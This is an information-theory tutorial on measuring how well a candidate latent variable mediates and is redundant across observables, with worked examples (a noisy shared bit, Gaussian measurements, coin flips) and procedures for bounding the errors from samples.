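# Estimating the mediation and redundancy errors of candidate latent variables from sampled data

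## Natural latents and the two errors to be measured

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the dependence among several recorded quantities and that an observer can determine from any one of them alone. A standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. A precise measurement of either of two well-separated chunks of the gas reveals the temperature. Once an observer knows the temperature, learning the state of the molecules in one chunk provides almost no further information about the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea to find out when two models of the same world must contain the same concept. The models might belong to two people or to a person and an AI system, or they might be an old and a new scientific theory.

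Outside of textbook cases, both properties hold only approximately. Each has an error, measured in bits, that depends on the probability distribution behind the data. A dataset provides only samples from that distribution, so measuring the errors is a statistical problem as well as a mathematical one.

The observables X1, ..., Xn are the recorded variables among which someone looks for a latent, and X denotes all of them together. An observable can be a group of measurements, such as a thousand coin flips or a patch of an image. A latent, written Λ (capital lambda), is any variable with a rule that assigns it a value given the observables. The rule may be deterministic ("take the average of X1") or random ("given the flips, draw a value for the coin's bias from the posterior distribution"). The rule and the distribution of X together fix the joint distribution of X and Λ, so a latent's errors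 depend only on that rule and the distribution of X. A candidate latent is one that a person or an algorithm has proposed and whose errors nobody has yet measured.

### Entropy and the quantities built from it

The entropy H(A) of a variable A is the probability-weighted average of log2(1/P(a)) over its values, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 5% of the time has 0.05 × log2(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log2(1/0.95) = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives the formula by counting messages. A source with entropy H produces roughly 2^(NH) typical strings of length N, so a string takes about NH bits to encode. A thousand flips of the 5% coin therefore compress to about 286 bits.

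The conditional entropy H(A|B) = H(A,B) − H(B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after seeing B. Witten uses the example of a noisy telephone line on which Alice sends letters and Bob mishears some of them. If Alice sends fair bits and the line flips one in twenty at random, Bob is left with 0.286 bits of uncertainty about each bit sent.

Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty that goes away:

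I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

On Alice's line, the mutual information between A and B is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits per letter. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent.

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is the average amount that learning B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. Conditioning on C can lower or raise the mutual information between A and B. If A, B and C are three copies of one fair coin, then I(A;B) is 1 bit and I(A;B|C) is 0. If A and B are separate fair coins and C records whether they match, then I(A;B) is 0 and I(A;B|C) is 1 bit, because B and C together determine A. A badly chosen latent can create dependence in the same way.

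The KL divergence D(P‖Q) compares a true distribution P with a hypothesis Q. It is the average of log2(P/Q) under P, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If P is the 5% coin and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.714 bits per flip. Swapping them gives 1.198 bits, so the order matters. Witten shows that mutual information is itself a KL divergence, where P is the joint distribution of A and B and Q is the product of their separate distributions.

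That last fact suggests how to handle more than two variables. The total correlation of X1, ..., Xn is the KL divergence from their joint distribution to the product of their separate ones, which works out to

TC(X) = H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) − H(X1, ..., Xn)

Three copies of a fair coin have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, notes that total correlation reduces to mutual information when n = 2 and is zero only when the variables are independent. Some other generalizations of mutual information can be zero even for strongly correlated variables, which would make them useless as a measure of error. Austin also notes that replacing each Xj with a function of Xj cannot increase total correlation. Recording the variables more coarsely can therefore reduce the measured dependence among them but not increase it.

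### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, require two things of a latent. The first is mediation: the observables must be independent given Λ, so that for all values

P(x1, ..., xn | λ) = P(x1|λ) × ... × P(xn|λ)

For example, suppose a die with an unknown bias is rolled many times. The rolls are dependent, since a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but they are independent given the bias.

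When the equation fails, the error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one that the condition would require:

mediation error = D( P(Λ,X) ‖ P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) ... P(Xn|Λ) )

A latent mediates to within ε if this number is at most ε. The expression looks forbidding but simplifies quickly. The true distribution P(Λ,X) is P(Λ) P(X|Λ), so P(Λ) cancels in the ratio and the logarithm becomes log P(x|λ) minus the sum of the terms log P(xj|λ). Now average over the true distribution. The average of −log P(x|λ) is H(X|Λ), and the average of −log P(xj|λ) is H(Xj|Λ). Hence

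mediation error = H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X|Λ)

This is the total correlation with every term conditioned on Λ, and *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (2018) calls this quantity conditional total correlation. With two observables, it is H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ) − H(X1,X2|Λ), which equals I(X1;X2|Λ).

The other requirement, redundancy, is that each observable on its own determines Λ, so there are functions with Λ = f1(X1) = ... = fn(Xn). Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can recover from any one of several small patches of the frame. In the approximate case, they require H(Λ|Xj) ≤ ε for every j. Each observable therefore has its own redundancy error, and the condition holds if the largest is at most ε.

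This error is a KL divergence as well. Suppose someone sees Xj and then draws two values of Λ independently from P(Λ|Xj). If Xj determines Λ, the two draws always agree. The redundancy error is the divergence from the real situation, in which both copies of Λ are always equal, to this one. The log-ratio comes to −log P(λ|xj), and its average is H(Λ|Xj). *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* puts the result in plain terms, as the average number of bits needed to specify Λ for someone who already has the observable. Both errors are therefore in the same unit, which is what allows the theorem below to add them. (There are looser versions of redundancy, which tolerate randomness in Λ or allow all the observables but one to be used together; Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a machine-checked proof that for two observables a latent with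 small errors of the random kind guarantees the existence of one with small errors of the kind defined here, up to a constant factor.)

For Λ to be a natural latent, its mediation and redundancy errors must both be small. Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. A constant latent has zero redundancy error because its value is never uncertain, but *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* points out that its mediation error equals the total correlation of the data. Setting Λ = X gives perfect mediation but usually large redundancy errors.

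### Why small errors matter

The two conditions matter because of a theorem about translating between latents. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the observables but explain it with different latents. If Bob's latent mediates between the observables and Alice's is redundant across them, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Intuitively, a mediator must contain all the information that X1 and X2 share, and a redundant latent contains only shared information. A natural latent is therefore approximately a function of every other latent that mediates, so Alice can be confident of translating hers into Bob's terms without knowing what Bob's latent is. No weaker condition would give her this guarantee. Bob might be using X1 or X2 itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which makes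 it redundant by definition.

For two observables the error form of the theorem is short. If Λ mediates to within ε_med, and Λ′ is redundant to within ε_red, then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which a coin's bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, records the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty in that case is about 1 bit. The theorem then bounds the entropy of the median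 given the bias at about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately, instead of using the larger one twice, tightens the bound to 0.058 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so for 1,000 rolls of a die they advise treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables instead of treating each roll as its own. Each set of 500 also gives a lot of information about the die's bias, while a single roll gives little.

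### A noisy shared bit

A smaller example, whose errors can be computed by hand, will be the test case for the estimation methods. Let B be a fair bit. The first observable, X1, consists of B followed by k bits of private noise, all fair and independent of everything else. The second observable, X2, consists of C and another k bits of private noise, where C is a copy of B that is flipped with probability 0.05. The candidate latent is Λ = B, which qualifies as a latent because it is given by the rule "take the first bit of X1".

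To someone who knows B, what remains unknown in X1 is k bits of noise, so H(X1|B) = k. In X2 there remain the k bits of noise and the question of whether the flip happened, so H(X2|B) = k + 0.286. The two sets of unknowns have nothing to do with each other, and the joint conditional entropy is their sum, 2k + 0.286. The mediation error is

k + (k + 0.286) − (2k + 0.286) = 0

For redundancy, X1 contains B, so H(B|X1) = 0. The only information X2 gives about B is C, which differs from B 5% of the time, since the noise bits are unrelated to B. So H(B|X2) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, which is 0.286 bits.

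The dependence that B has to explain comes out of the same bookkeeping. Each observable has k + 1 fair bits, and the joint entropy is H(X1) + H(X2|X1) = (k + 1) + (k + 0.286). Therefore

I(X1;X2) = 2(k + 1) − (2k + 1.286) = 0.714 bits

which is the capacity of Alice's line to carry one fair bit, as it should be, since B and C are the only link between the two observables.

It is worth comparing B with some other candidates on the same data.

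| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error from X1 | Redundancy error from X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 0.714 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.286 |
| C | 0 | 0.286 | 0 |
| All of X1 | 0 | 0 | k + 0.286 |
| Whether the flip happened | 1 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

The largest redundancy error in the last row is no worse than that of B, even though neither observable carries any information about whether the flip happened. The error is low only because the flip is a rare event with 0.286 bits of entropy, and H(Λ|Xj) can never exceed H(Λ). The mediation error is higher than that of the constant. Someone who knows whether the flip happened can compute C from B exactly, so conditioning on this latent raises the dependence between B and C from 0.714 bits to 1 bit. A report that gives small redundancy errors but omits either the mediation error or the entropy of the latent can describe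 a worthless latent.

B and C also illustrate the theorem. Both mediate exactly and both are redundant to within 0.286 bits, so each should nearly determine the other. The general bound on H(B|C) is 2 × 0.286 = 0.573 bits, after rounding. The sharper version, which uses B's two redundancy errors separately, gives 0 + 0.286 = 0.286 bits, the true value of H(B|C). There is no reason to prefer either latent as "the" natural latent of this data.

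An exact natural latent does not exist here either. Wentworth and Lorell show that two observables have one only if they are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2), that always holds. "The first bits agree" would be such a constraint if there were no flips, but the flips allow every value of X1 to occur with every value of X2. The only constraints that always hold are therefore constant ones, and X1 and X2 are not independent given a constant. Real data with any noise will usually lack an exact natural latent too, so the useful question is how large the errors are.

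### When there are only samples

The calculations so far used the probabilities directly. A dataset instead contains N joint records of X1 and X2, to which the rule for Λ adds a column. The entropies in the formulas are then unknown, so an analyst has to estimate them or test hypotheses about them.

A calculation of Witten's gives a rough idea of how much data this takes. If the truth is P and someone believes Q, then after N observations the data look like an event of probability about 2^(−N × D(P‖Q)) under Q, so the mistake is obvious once N × D(P‖Q) is much larger than 1. The constant latent mediates only if X1 and X2 are independent. The hypothesis that they are independent is off by 0.714 bits per row, so 20 rows are enough to make the data look like a 1-in-20,000 accident. Detecting a mediation error of 0.001 bits with the same certainty takes about 14,000 rows. An error far below 1/N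 bits is practically undetectable in N rows, so no dataset can distinguish a mediation error of exactly zero from a very small one.

This is the favourable case because the calculation assumes that P and Q are fully specified in advance. An analyst who does not know which bit of X1 matters has to learn the distribution from the same rows. Estimating the errors of B becomes harder as k grows, even though their exact values do not depend on k. With k = 10, each observable has 2,048 possible values, so there are about 4.2 million possible pairs. A frequency table built from 10,000 rows leaves nearly all of its cells empty, and most of the pairs that do appear will appear only once, which makes X1 look like an excellent predictor of X2 even if the two are unrelated.

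## Choosing the version of each condition and a tolerance

Before estimating any errors, an analyst has to choose among several versions of redundancy and many ways to group the observables, and set a tolerance for what counts as a small error. In one example below, the same latent on the same data has a redundancy error of 2.139 bits in one version and 0.030 bits in another. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict they like, so it is best to write the choices down first.

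### Deterministic or stochastic redundancy

The redundancy error defined earlier, H(Λ|Xj), is zero only if Xj determines Λ. The stochastic version is more lenient. It requires only that the other observables add nothing about Λ for someone who already has Xj, so its error is I(Λ; the others | Xj). By the definition of conditional mutual information this is H(Λ|Xj) − H(Λ|X), which rearranges to

H(Λ|Xj) = I(Λ; the others | Xj) + H(Λ|X)

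The last term is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing every observable. If Λ is a function of the data, that term is zero and the two versions give the same number, so the choice matters only when Λ is random given the data.

The noisy shared bit has a latent of this kind. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* describes a 1975 construction by the information theorist Aaron Wyner, which treats two noisy bits as separate corrupted copies of a hidden fair bit W. If B and C each differ from W independently with probability 0.0257, they differ from each other with probability 2 × 0.0257 × 0.9743 = 0.05, as in the example. W is unobserved, but drawing it from its posterior given B and C is a valid rule for a latent. W mediates exactly between B and C, but its stochastic redundancy error is 0.114 bits from each side, because either observable alone leaves 0.172 bits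 of uncertainty about W and the two together leave 0.058.

Is W better than B? The stochastic errors of W sum to 0.229 bits and those of B to 0.286, so W wins. With deterministic errors the sums are 0.344 and 0.286, and B wins. (Someone who compares the largest error instead of the sum would prefer W either way, so that is one more thing to settle in advance.)

The main drawback of the stochastic version is that it ignores irrelevant noise in the latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a latent that consists of a coin's bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future date. The coin flips carry no information about the rainfall, so the stochastic errors are the same as for the bias alone. Two people could each have a latent with tiny stochastic errors and still be unable to work out one from the other, because each latent contains different noise. In the deterministic version,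 the noise adds its full entropy to the error. This is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* can show that any two latents with small deterministic errors nearly determine each other.

Anyone who wants to claim that a latent translates between people or models should therefore use the deterministic version. The stochastic version is still useful for theory and for continuous latents. Reporting both takes little extra work because their redundancy errors differ by H(Λ|X). The analyst knows P(Λ|X), so they can estimate this difference by computing the entropy of P(Λ|X) for each row and averaging over the rows.

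### Strong or weak redundancy, and how to group the observables

Strong redundancy requires that any single observable suffice for Λ, while weak redundancy requires only that the observables still suffice when any one of them is left out. These conditions are the same with two observables but can differ greatly with many. For example, 999 rolls of a biased die give almost the same estimate of the bias as 1,000 rolls, while a single roll gives a very poor estimate.

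*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* includes a Gaussian example in which all the errors can be calculated exactly. A hidden quantity θ has a standard normal distribution, and each of 24 measurements is θ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The candidate latent is θ itself, which mediates exactly because the noise terms are independent.

For redundancy, it helps to work with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The precision of θ is 1 before any measurement, and each measurement adds 1/0.5² = 4, so after m measurements it is 1 + 4m. The information that further normal data provide about θ is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which they raise the precision. Someone with one measurement has a precision of 5, and someone with all 24 has 97. The strong stochastic error is therefore

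½ log2(97/5) = 2.139 bits

With 23 measurements, the precision is 93, so the weak error is ½ log2(97/93) = 0.030 bits. θ looks like an excellent natural latent under the weak version but a poor one under the strong version.

The remedy is the same as for the die rolls earlier, to treat each group of measurements as one observable. With two groups of 12, each group gives a precision of 49, and the error is ½ log2(97/49) = 0.493 bits. Other groupings fall in between:

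| Observables | Strong error of θ | Weak error of θ | Mediation error of a constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 single measurements | 2.139 | 0.030 | 24.6 |
| 4 groups of 6 | 0.978 | 0.205 | 5.99 |
| 3 groups of 8 | 0.778 | 0.289 | 4.27 |
| 2 groups of 12 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 2.31 |

The strong error falls as the groups get bigger because a larger group determines θ more precisely. Merging measurements into groups also can't increase the mediation error. The total dependence among the single measurements given Λ is the dependence between groups plus the dependence inside each group, and after grouping, only the dependence between groups counts. For example, if measurements 1 and 2 share an error because they come from the same faulty instrument, θ still mediates perfectly when they are in the same group, but not when they are in different groups.

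Grouping can make any candidate look better, and never worse, on both strong redundancy and mediation. If all the observables are in one group, Λ = X satisfies both conditions perfectly but is uninformative. The last column of the table is a partial safeguard, since it shows how much dependence the grouping leaves for a latent to explain. The main safeguard is to choose the groups for reasons unrelated to the errors. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture observables that are separate in space or time, such as two regions of a gas or two periods of a record. Two or three groups are enough to show that two people's latents match.

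More data raises the 0.493 slightly. With m measurements in each half, the error is ½ log2((1 + 8m)/(1 + 4m)), which approaches half a bit as m grows. This is because adding the second half of the data to the first roughly halves the variance, and halving a variance gives half a bit of information however small the variance already was. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* reports the same limit for two long runs of rolls of a biased die, and argues that it holds for any well-behaved statistical model with one unknown parameter.

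### Rounding a continuous latent

All the errors of θ in the table are stochastic, because the deterministic error H(θ|Xj) is infinite. Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, however good the measurements are. Differential entropy, a formula for continuous variables, gives a finite value of −0.76 bits for θ given 12 measurements, but it can't serve as an error because it depends on the units. Expressing θ in hundredths would add 6.64 bits. The stochastic error doesn't depend on the units because they cancel in the ratio of variances that determines it.

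To use the deterministic version, the analyst has to round θ first. This is what *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* means by a die's bias "to reasonable precision". The precision matters a lot. For two groups of 12 measurements, the approximate figures in bits are:

| Latent | Its entropy | Deterministic redundancy error | Mediation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of θ | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.51 |
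| θ to the nearest whole number | 2.10 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| θ to the nearest half | 3.06 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| θ to the nearest tenth | 5.37 | 2.59 | 0.001 |

Coarse rounding gives small redundancy errors because the rounded value is uncertain only when θ is near a boundary between bins. But it also discards detail that the two groups share, which adds mediation error. Bins about 0.8 wide give roughly half a bit of each error, and no width does much better. Rounding to whole numbers gives a redundancy error of 0.37 bits. Of this, 0.26 bits is H(Λ|X), the uncertainty that would remain even after seeing all 24 measurements, and the other 0.11 bits is the stochastic error.

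The median of the coin flips in the previous section, which has a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, has the same drawback. It is a poor natural latent between two batches of 1,000 flips, because the batches share about 3.9 bits of information and about 2.9 of those bits are still shared given the median.

Too much precision can do more damage if the latent comes from the pooled data. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the average frequencies in a set of die rolls are not a natural latent, although the bias is. The average gives the exact counts, so anyone who has the average and all the rolls but one can work out the last roll. Similarly, for the two batches of coin flips, if Λ is the exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips, subtracting the heads in the first batch gives the heads in the second. The mediation error is then about 5.1 bits, which is more than the 3.9 bits for a constant latent.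 Wentworth and Lorell say that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this kind of low-order detail.

### What counts as a small error

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* works through a latent with a mediation error of 0.9 bits, which passes if 0.9 bits is small for one's purposes. The same condition applies to any error, so the error has to be compared with something.

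Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, describes joint work with Jeremy Gillen that provides a natural comparison. Two trivial latents from the previous section, a constant and a copy of X1, exist for any pair of observables:

| Trivial latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error from X1 | Redundancy error from X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | I(X1;X2) | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | H(X1\|X2) |

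A copy of X2 works the same way, with an error of H(X2|X1). So an analyst can always achieve a total error equal to the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) without discovering anything. The constant is better when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy is better when each nearly determines the other.

In the shared-bit example with k = 10 bits of private noise, the total error is 0.714 bits for the constant and 10.286 for a copy of X1, so B beats the baseline with 0.286. B improves on the copy by discarding the ten noise bits. Without private noise, X1 would consist of B alone, so B would be the trivial copy. Its error would still be 0.286 bits, but it would no longer beat the baseline.

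Without this comparison, a fixed tolerance can give badly wrong results, even one that seems as strict as 0.1 bits. Two flips of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 match with probability 2/3, so they share only 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits, and a constant latent passes. The bias mediates exactly but fails because its stochastic redundancy error is about 0.2 bits from each flip. Wentworth and Lorell use two flips as an example of data with no good natural latent, because one flip gives so little information about the bias.

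Harwood also proves that any latent that is a function of the two observables has H(Λ|X1) ≤ H(X2|X1). Once X1 is known, X2 determines Λ, so specifying Λ takes at most H(X2|X1) more bits on average. When the observables nearly determine each other, every function of them therefore has small redundancy errors, so a small error is not evidence for a particular candidate.

Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for the best latents for a family of distributions that runs from perfect correlation to independence. The total error of the best deterministic latent stayed close to the trivial baseline throughout. The search returned the copy when the correlation was strong and switched abruptly to the constant as it weakened. This is only one family, although Harwood reports similar results for others. These findings suggest that a candidate with an error well below the baseline reflects real structure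 in the data, such as private noise that the latent leaves out.

A tolerance can also be too strict for any latent to meet. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives an identity that holds for every latent over every pair of observables. The two stochastic redundancy errors add up to

I(Λ;X) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The information in Λ that cannot be read from a single observable equals the information Λ contains beyond the shared information, plus the shared information that Λ does not explain. For W in the shared-bit example, this gives 0.942 − 0.714 + 0 = 0.229 bits after rounding, as before.

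For a pair of normal variables, the identity and a known result about Wyner's problem give the whole trade-off. Let ρ be the correlation between the two observables, and let r be the correlation that remains given Λ. The mediation error is then −½ log2(1 − r²), and the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 + r))

The averages of the two groups of 12 measurements have a correlation of 0.980. With r = 0, the formula gives a minimum redundancy error of 0.493 bits, which equals the error of θ, so no exact mediator does better than θ. Allowing 0.1 bits of mediation error, about 4% of the information the groups share, lowers the minimum redundancy error to 0.27 bits. When the mediation error is 0.20 bits, the minimum redundancy error is also 0.20 bits. No latent of any kind has all its errors below that, so a tolerance of 0.1 bits would reject every possible candidate.

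Whether an error is small enough also depends on the entropy of the latent. By the translation theorem, if Bob's latent mediates exactly, it leaves at most 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If Alice rounds θ to the nearest whole number, this bound is 0.74 bits, which is a useful guarantee because her latent has 2.10 bits of entropy. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, the bound is 5.18 bits out of 5.37, so it guarantees almost nothing.

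A reasonable tolerance is therefore a stated fraction of the trivial baseline, small relative to the entropy of the latent but no smaller than the sample size can resolve.

### From a stochastic latent to a deterministic one

Suppose a search finds a random latent with small stochastic errors. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a deterministic latent with small errors must then also exist, and offered $500 for a proof. In August 2025 they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. By their result, stochastic errors of at most ε would guarantee a deterministic latent with errors of at most about 9ε.

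Gillen and Harwood found that the proof was wrong. Its first step replaced Λ with a fresh draw that depends on only one of the observables. This makes one redundancy error exactly zero, and an earlier lemma was supposed to show that the other grows by at most a constant factor. In numerical counterexamples, some with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹⁰, the factor grew without limit. The conjecture still looked plausible, because in Gillen and Harwood's experiments the best deterministic total never seemed to exceed twice the best stochastic one.

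Lorell's machine-checked proof of August 2026 settled the question for two observables with finitely many values. For any such pair there is a deterministic function of the observables, Γ (capital gamma), such that for every latent Λ

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ]

where C is the same for all distributions. The first proof had C = 1771. Further machine-checked proofs brought it down to 698 and then to 96, and another showed that no value below 1.948 can work. Lorell expects the true value to be somewhere between 2 and 5. A separate proof covers any number of observables, for both strong and weak redundancy, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

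The theorem matters for the theory, but with C = 96 its bound is too loose to be useful for most datasets. In the shared-bit example, the bound improves on the constant latent's total of 0.714 bits only if the stochastic latent's total is below about 0.0074 bits. Wyner's hidden bit W has a total of 0.229 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total of at most 22 bits, while B achieves 0.286. If C turned out to be 2, the bound for W would be 0.457 bits, which beats the constant. For now, an analyst who has a good random latent and wants a deterministic one should construct a candidate and measure its errors directly.

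The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. It is not always possible to keep the mediation error of Γ no higher than that of Λ while the redundancy errors grow by at most a constant factor. The AI model Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample that uses the shared bit without its private noise. Let Λ reveal B with probability 0.01 and otherwise show a blank. Its mediation error is 0.99 × 0.714 = 0.706 bits, and its redundancy errors sum to 0.01 × 0.286 = 0.003 bits.

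Suppose a deterministic latent must have a mediation error of at most 0.706. A constant latent has an error of 0.714, which is slightly too high, so the latent must be a non-constant function of B and C. In the two-by-two table of their possible values, each row or column in which the function varies adds 0.143 bits to the total redundancy error. The function must vary in at least two of them, because the four cells form a ring in which neighbours share a row or column, and a value that changes on the way around the ring must change again to return to where it started. The total redundancy error is therefore at least 0.286 bits, 100 times that of Λ. This ratio grows as the probability of revealing B shrinks, reaching 1,000 at a probability of 0.001, so no constant factor can bound it.

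The random latent has an advantage because it can mix "reveal B" with "reveal nothing" in any proportion, while a deterministic latent has to pick one. However, if the analyst tolerates 0.01 bits more mediation error than Λ has, the constant latent qualifies and the counterexample disappears. A mediation tolerance should therefore include some slack, especially when it is based on the errors of a random latent.

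## Measuring redundancy error by prediction

Deterministic redundancy is easier to check from samples than mediation, because one good predictor of Λ from Xj is enough to show that H(Λ|Xj) is small, and mediation error has no comparable bound. The predictor can work in any way, and the data can come from any distribution.

### Log loss as an upper bound

A predictor q looks at xj and assigns a probability q(λ|xj) to each possible value of Λ. Its log loss on a row is log2(1/q(λ|xj)), where λ is the value Λ actually takes. The loss is 0 if the predictor was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave the true value a probability of one half, and 6.64 bits if it gave the true value 1%. If p is the true conditional distribution, the expected loss (the cross-entropy) splits into two parts:

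E[log2 1/q(Λ|Xj)] = E[log2 1/p(Λ|Xj)] + E[log2 p(Λ|Xj)/q(Λ|Xj)]

The expected loss of a predictor q is H(Λ|Xj) plus the KL divergence between the true distribution p and q, averaged over Xj. This divergence is never negative, so the expected loss is at least H(Λ|Xj), and the excess measures how far q is from p.

In the shared-bit example, a predictor of B that reads the first bit of X2 and assigns probability 0.95 to B matching it has an expected loss of 0.286 bits, which equals the redundancy error. An overconfident predictor that assigns probability 0.99 to a match has an expected loss of 0.346 bits. One that ignores X2 and always assigns probability 0.5 to each value of B has a loss of 1 bit. All three losses are upper bounds on the redundancy error, and the lowest is the most informative. The k bits of private noise don't increase the loss once the predictor has learned to ignore them,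 but they would make a frequency table unreliable.

### A confidence limit

The average loss on held-out rows is an estimate of the expected loss, and it could miss rare but very large losses. A predictor that assigns zero probability to a value that can occur has an infinite expected loss, even if no such row appears in the sample. Setting a minimum predicted probability prevents this, for example by mixing 98% of the prediction with 2% of a uniform guess. With two possible values, no probability then falls below 0.01 and no loss exceeds about 6.64 bits. The limit has to apply to the probabilities, because capping the recorded losses instead would understate the predictor's worst mistakes, and the result would no longer be an upper bound.

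McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a confidence interval for this situation. If losses lie between 0 and F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N independent held-out rows is within

F × √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of the expected loss. With F = 6.64, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.090 bits. If the average loss for B given X2 is 0.29 bits, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that H(B|X2) is at most 0.38. The margin doesn't depend on the size of Xj, which could be one bit or an hour of video. But it shrinks only with the square root of N, so a margin of 0.01 bits would take about 800,000 rows.

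This interval is often wider than necessary. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that intervals of this type in effect assume the largest variance the range allows. The variance of log losses is usually much lower, because most are close to zero and only a few are large. Maurer and Pontil's interval uses the observed variance instead, and its margin in this example is about 0.03 bits.

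### The procedure

1. Choose or fit the rule for Λ on one part of the data, then freeze it.
2. Apply the rule to the remaining rows to label them. If the rule is random, draw one value per row.
3. On some of the labelled rows, train a separate predictor for each observable to minimize log loss. The predictor for Xj must not see the other observables.
4. On further rows, calibrate each predictor, so that outcomes it gives a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time, and apply the floor.
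5. On rows that have played no part so far, compute the average loss in bits for each observable. Report it with its upper confidence limit, beside H(Λ).

Most software reports log loss in nats, so multiplying by 1.443 converts the figures to bits. Each observable's limit should use δ/n in place of δ so that all n limits hold simultaneously.

A predictor that treats each combination of a latent's components as a separate label needs an enormous number of labels when there are many components. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) avoids this by predicting one component at a time, giving each predictor the true values of the earlier components, and adding up the losses. Predictors that ignore the earlier components also give an upper bound, though usually a higher one.

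In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) did something similar with real speech. They trained language models on transcripts and speech models on recordings to predict the same label, such as whether a line from a television comedy was sarcastic. Half the lines were sarcastic, so that label has an entropy of 1 bit. Their results imply losses of about 0.78 bits when predicting it from audio and 0.98 bits from text. For whether a sentence was a question, the losses were roughly 0.35 bits from audio and 0.73 bits from text. Neither label looks like a good candidate for a latent between text and audio, unless much better predictors exist.

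### Why accuracy is not enough

People often report a predictor's accuracy instead of its log loss. Fano's inequality converts one into the other. If a predictor's best guess is wrong with probability e, and Λ has M possible values, then

H(Λ|Xj) ≤ h(e) + e × log2(M − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. This is a special case of the log-loss bound. Take a predictor that gives its best guess a probability of 1 − e and divides the remaining e equally among the other M − 1 values. Its expected loss is exactly the right-hand side.

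At 95% accuracy, the bound is 0.286 bits with two possible values, 0.78 bits with 1,000, and 1.28 bits with a million. *Fano-Type Inequalities Based on General Conditional Information Measures over Countably Infinite Alphabets* (Sakai, 2018) notes that some distributions reach these bounds, so accuracy alone can't give a better one. With infinitely many values, the error rate can shrink to zero while the conditional entropy stays infinite, because every wrong guess lowers accuracy by the same amount, whether it leaves two possibilities open or a million.

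Accuracy is also misleading when Λ is rarely active. If Λ is 1 in 5% of rows and 0 otherwise, always guessing 0 is 95% accurate without using Xj. The problem gets worse when a latent has many such components. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, each image contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, and the task was to predict which ones from a summary vector computed by a vision model. Always answering "absent" was 71.9% accurate. The best predictor using this vector was about 90% accurate, but its loss was 20.6 bits out of an entropy of 39.9, so more than half of the uncertainty remained.

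A small error in bits guarantees good accuracy, because the best guess of Λ from Xj is wrong with probability at most half of H(Λ|Xj). An error of 0.1 bits therefore means at least 95% accuracy.

### The median of a batch of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's coin example is a useful test of this approach because its redundancy error can be computed exactly. X1 and X2 are the two batches of 1,000 flips, and Λ is the median of the first batch. X1 therefore determines Λ, and only the prediction from X2 can have any error.

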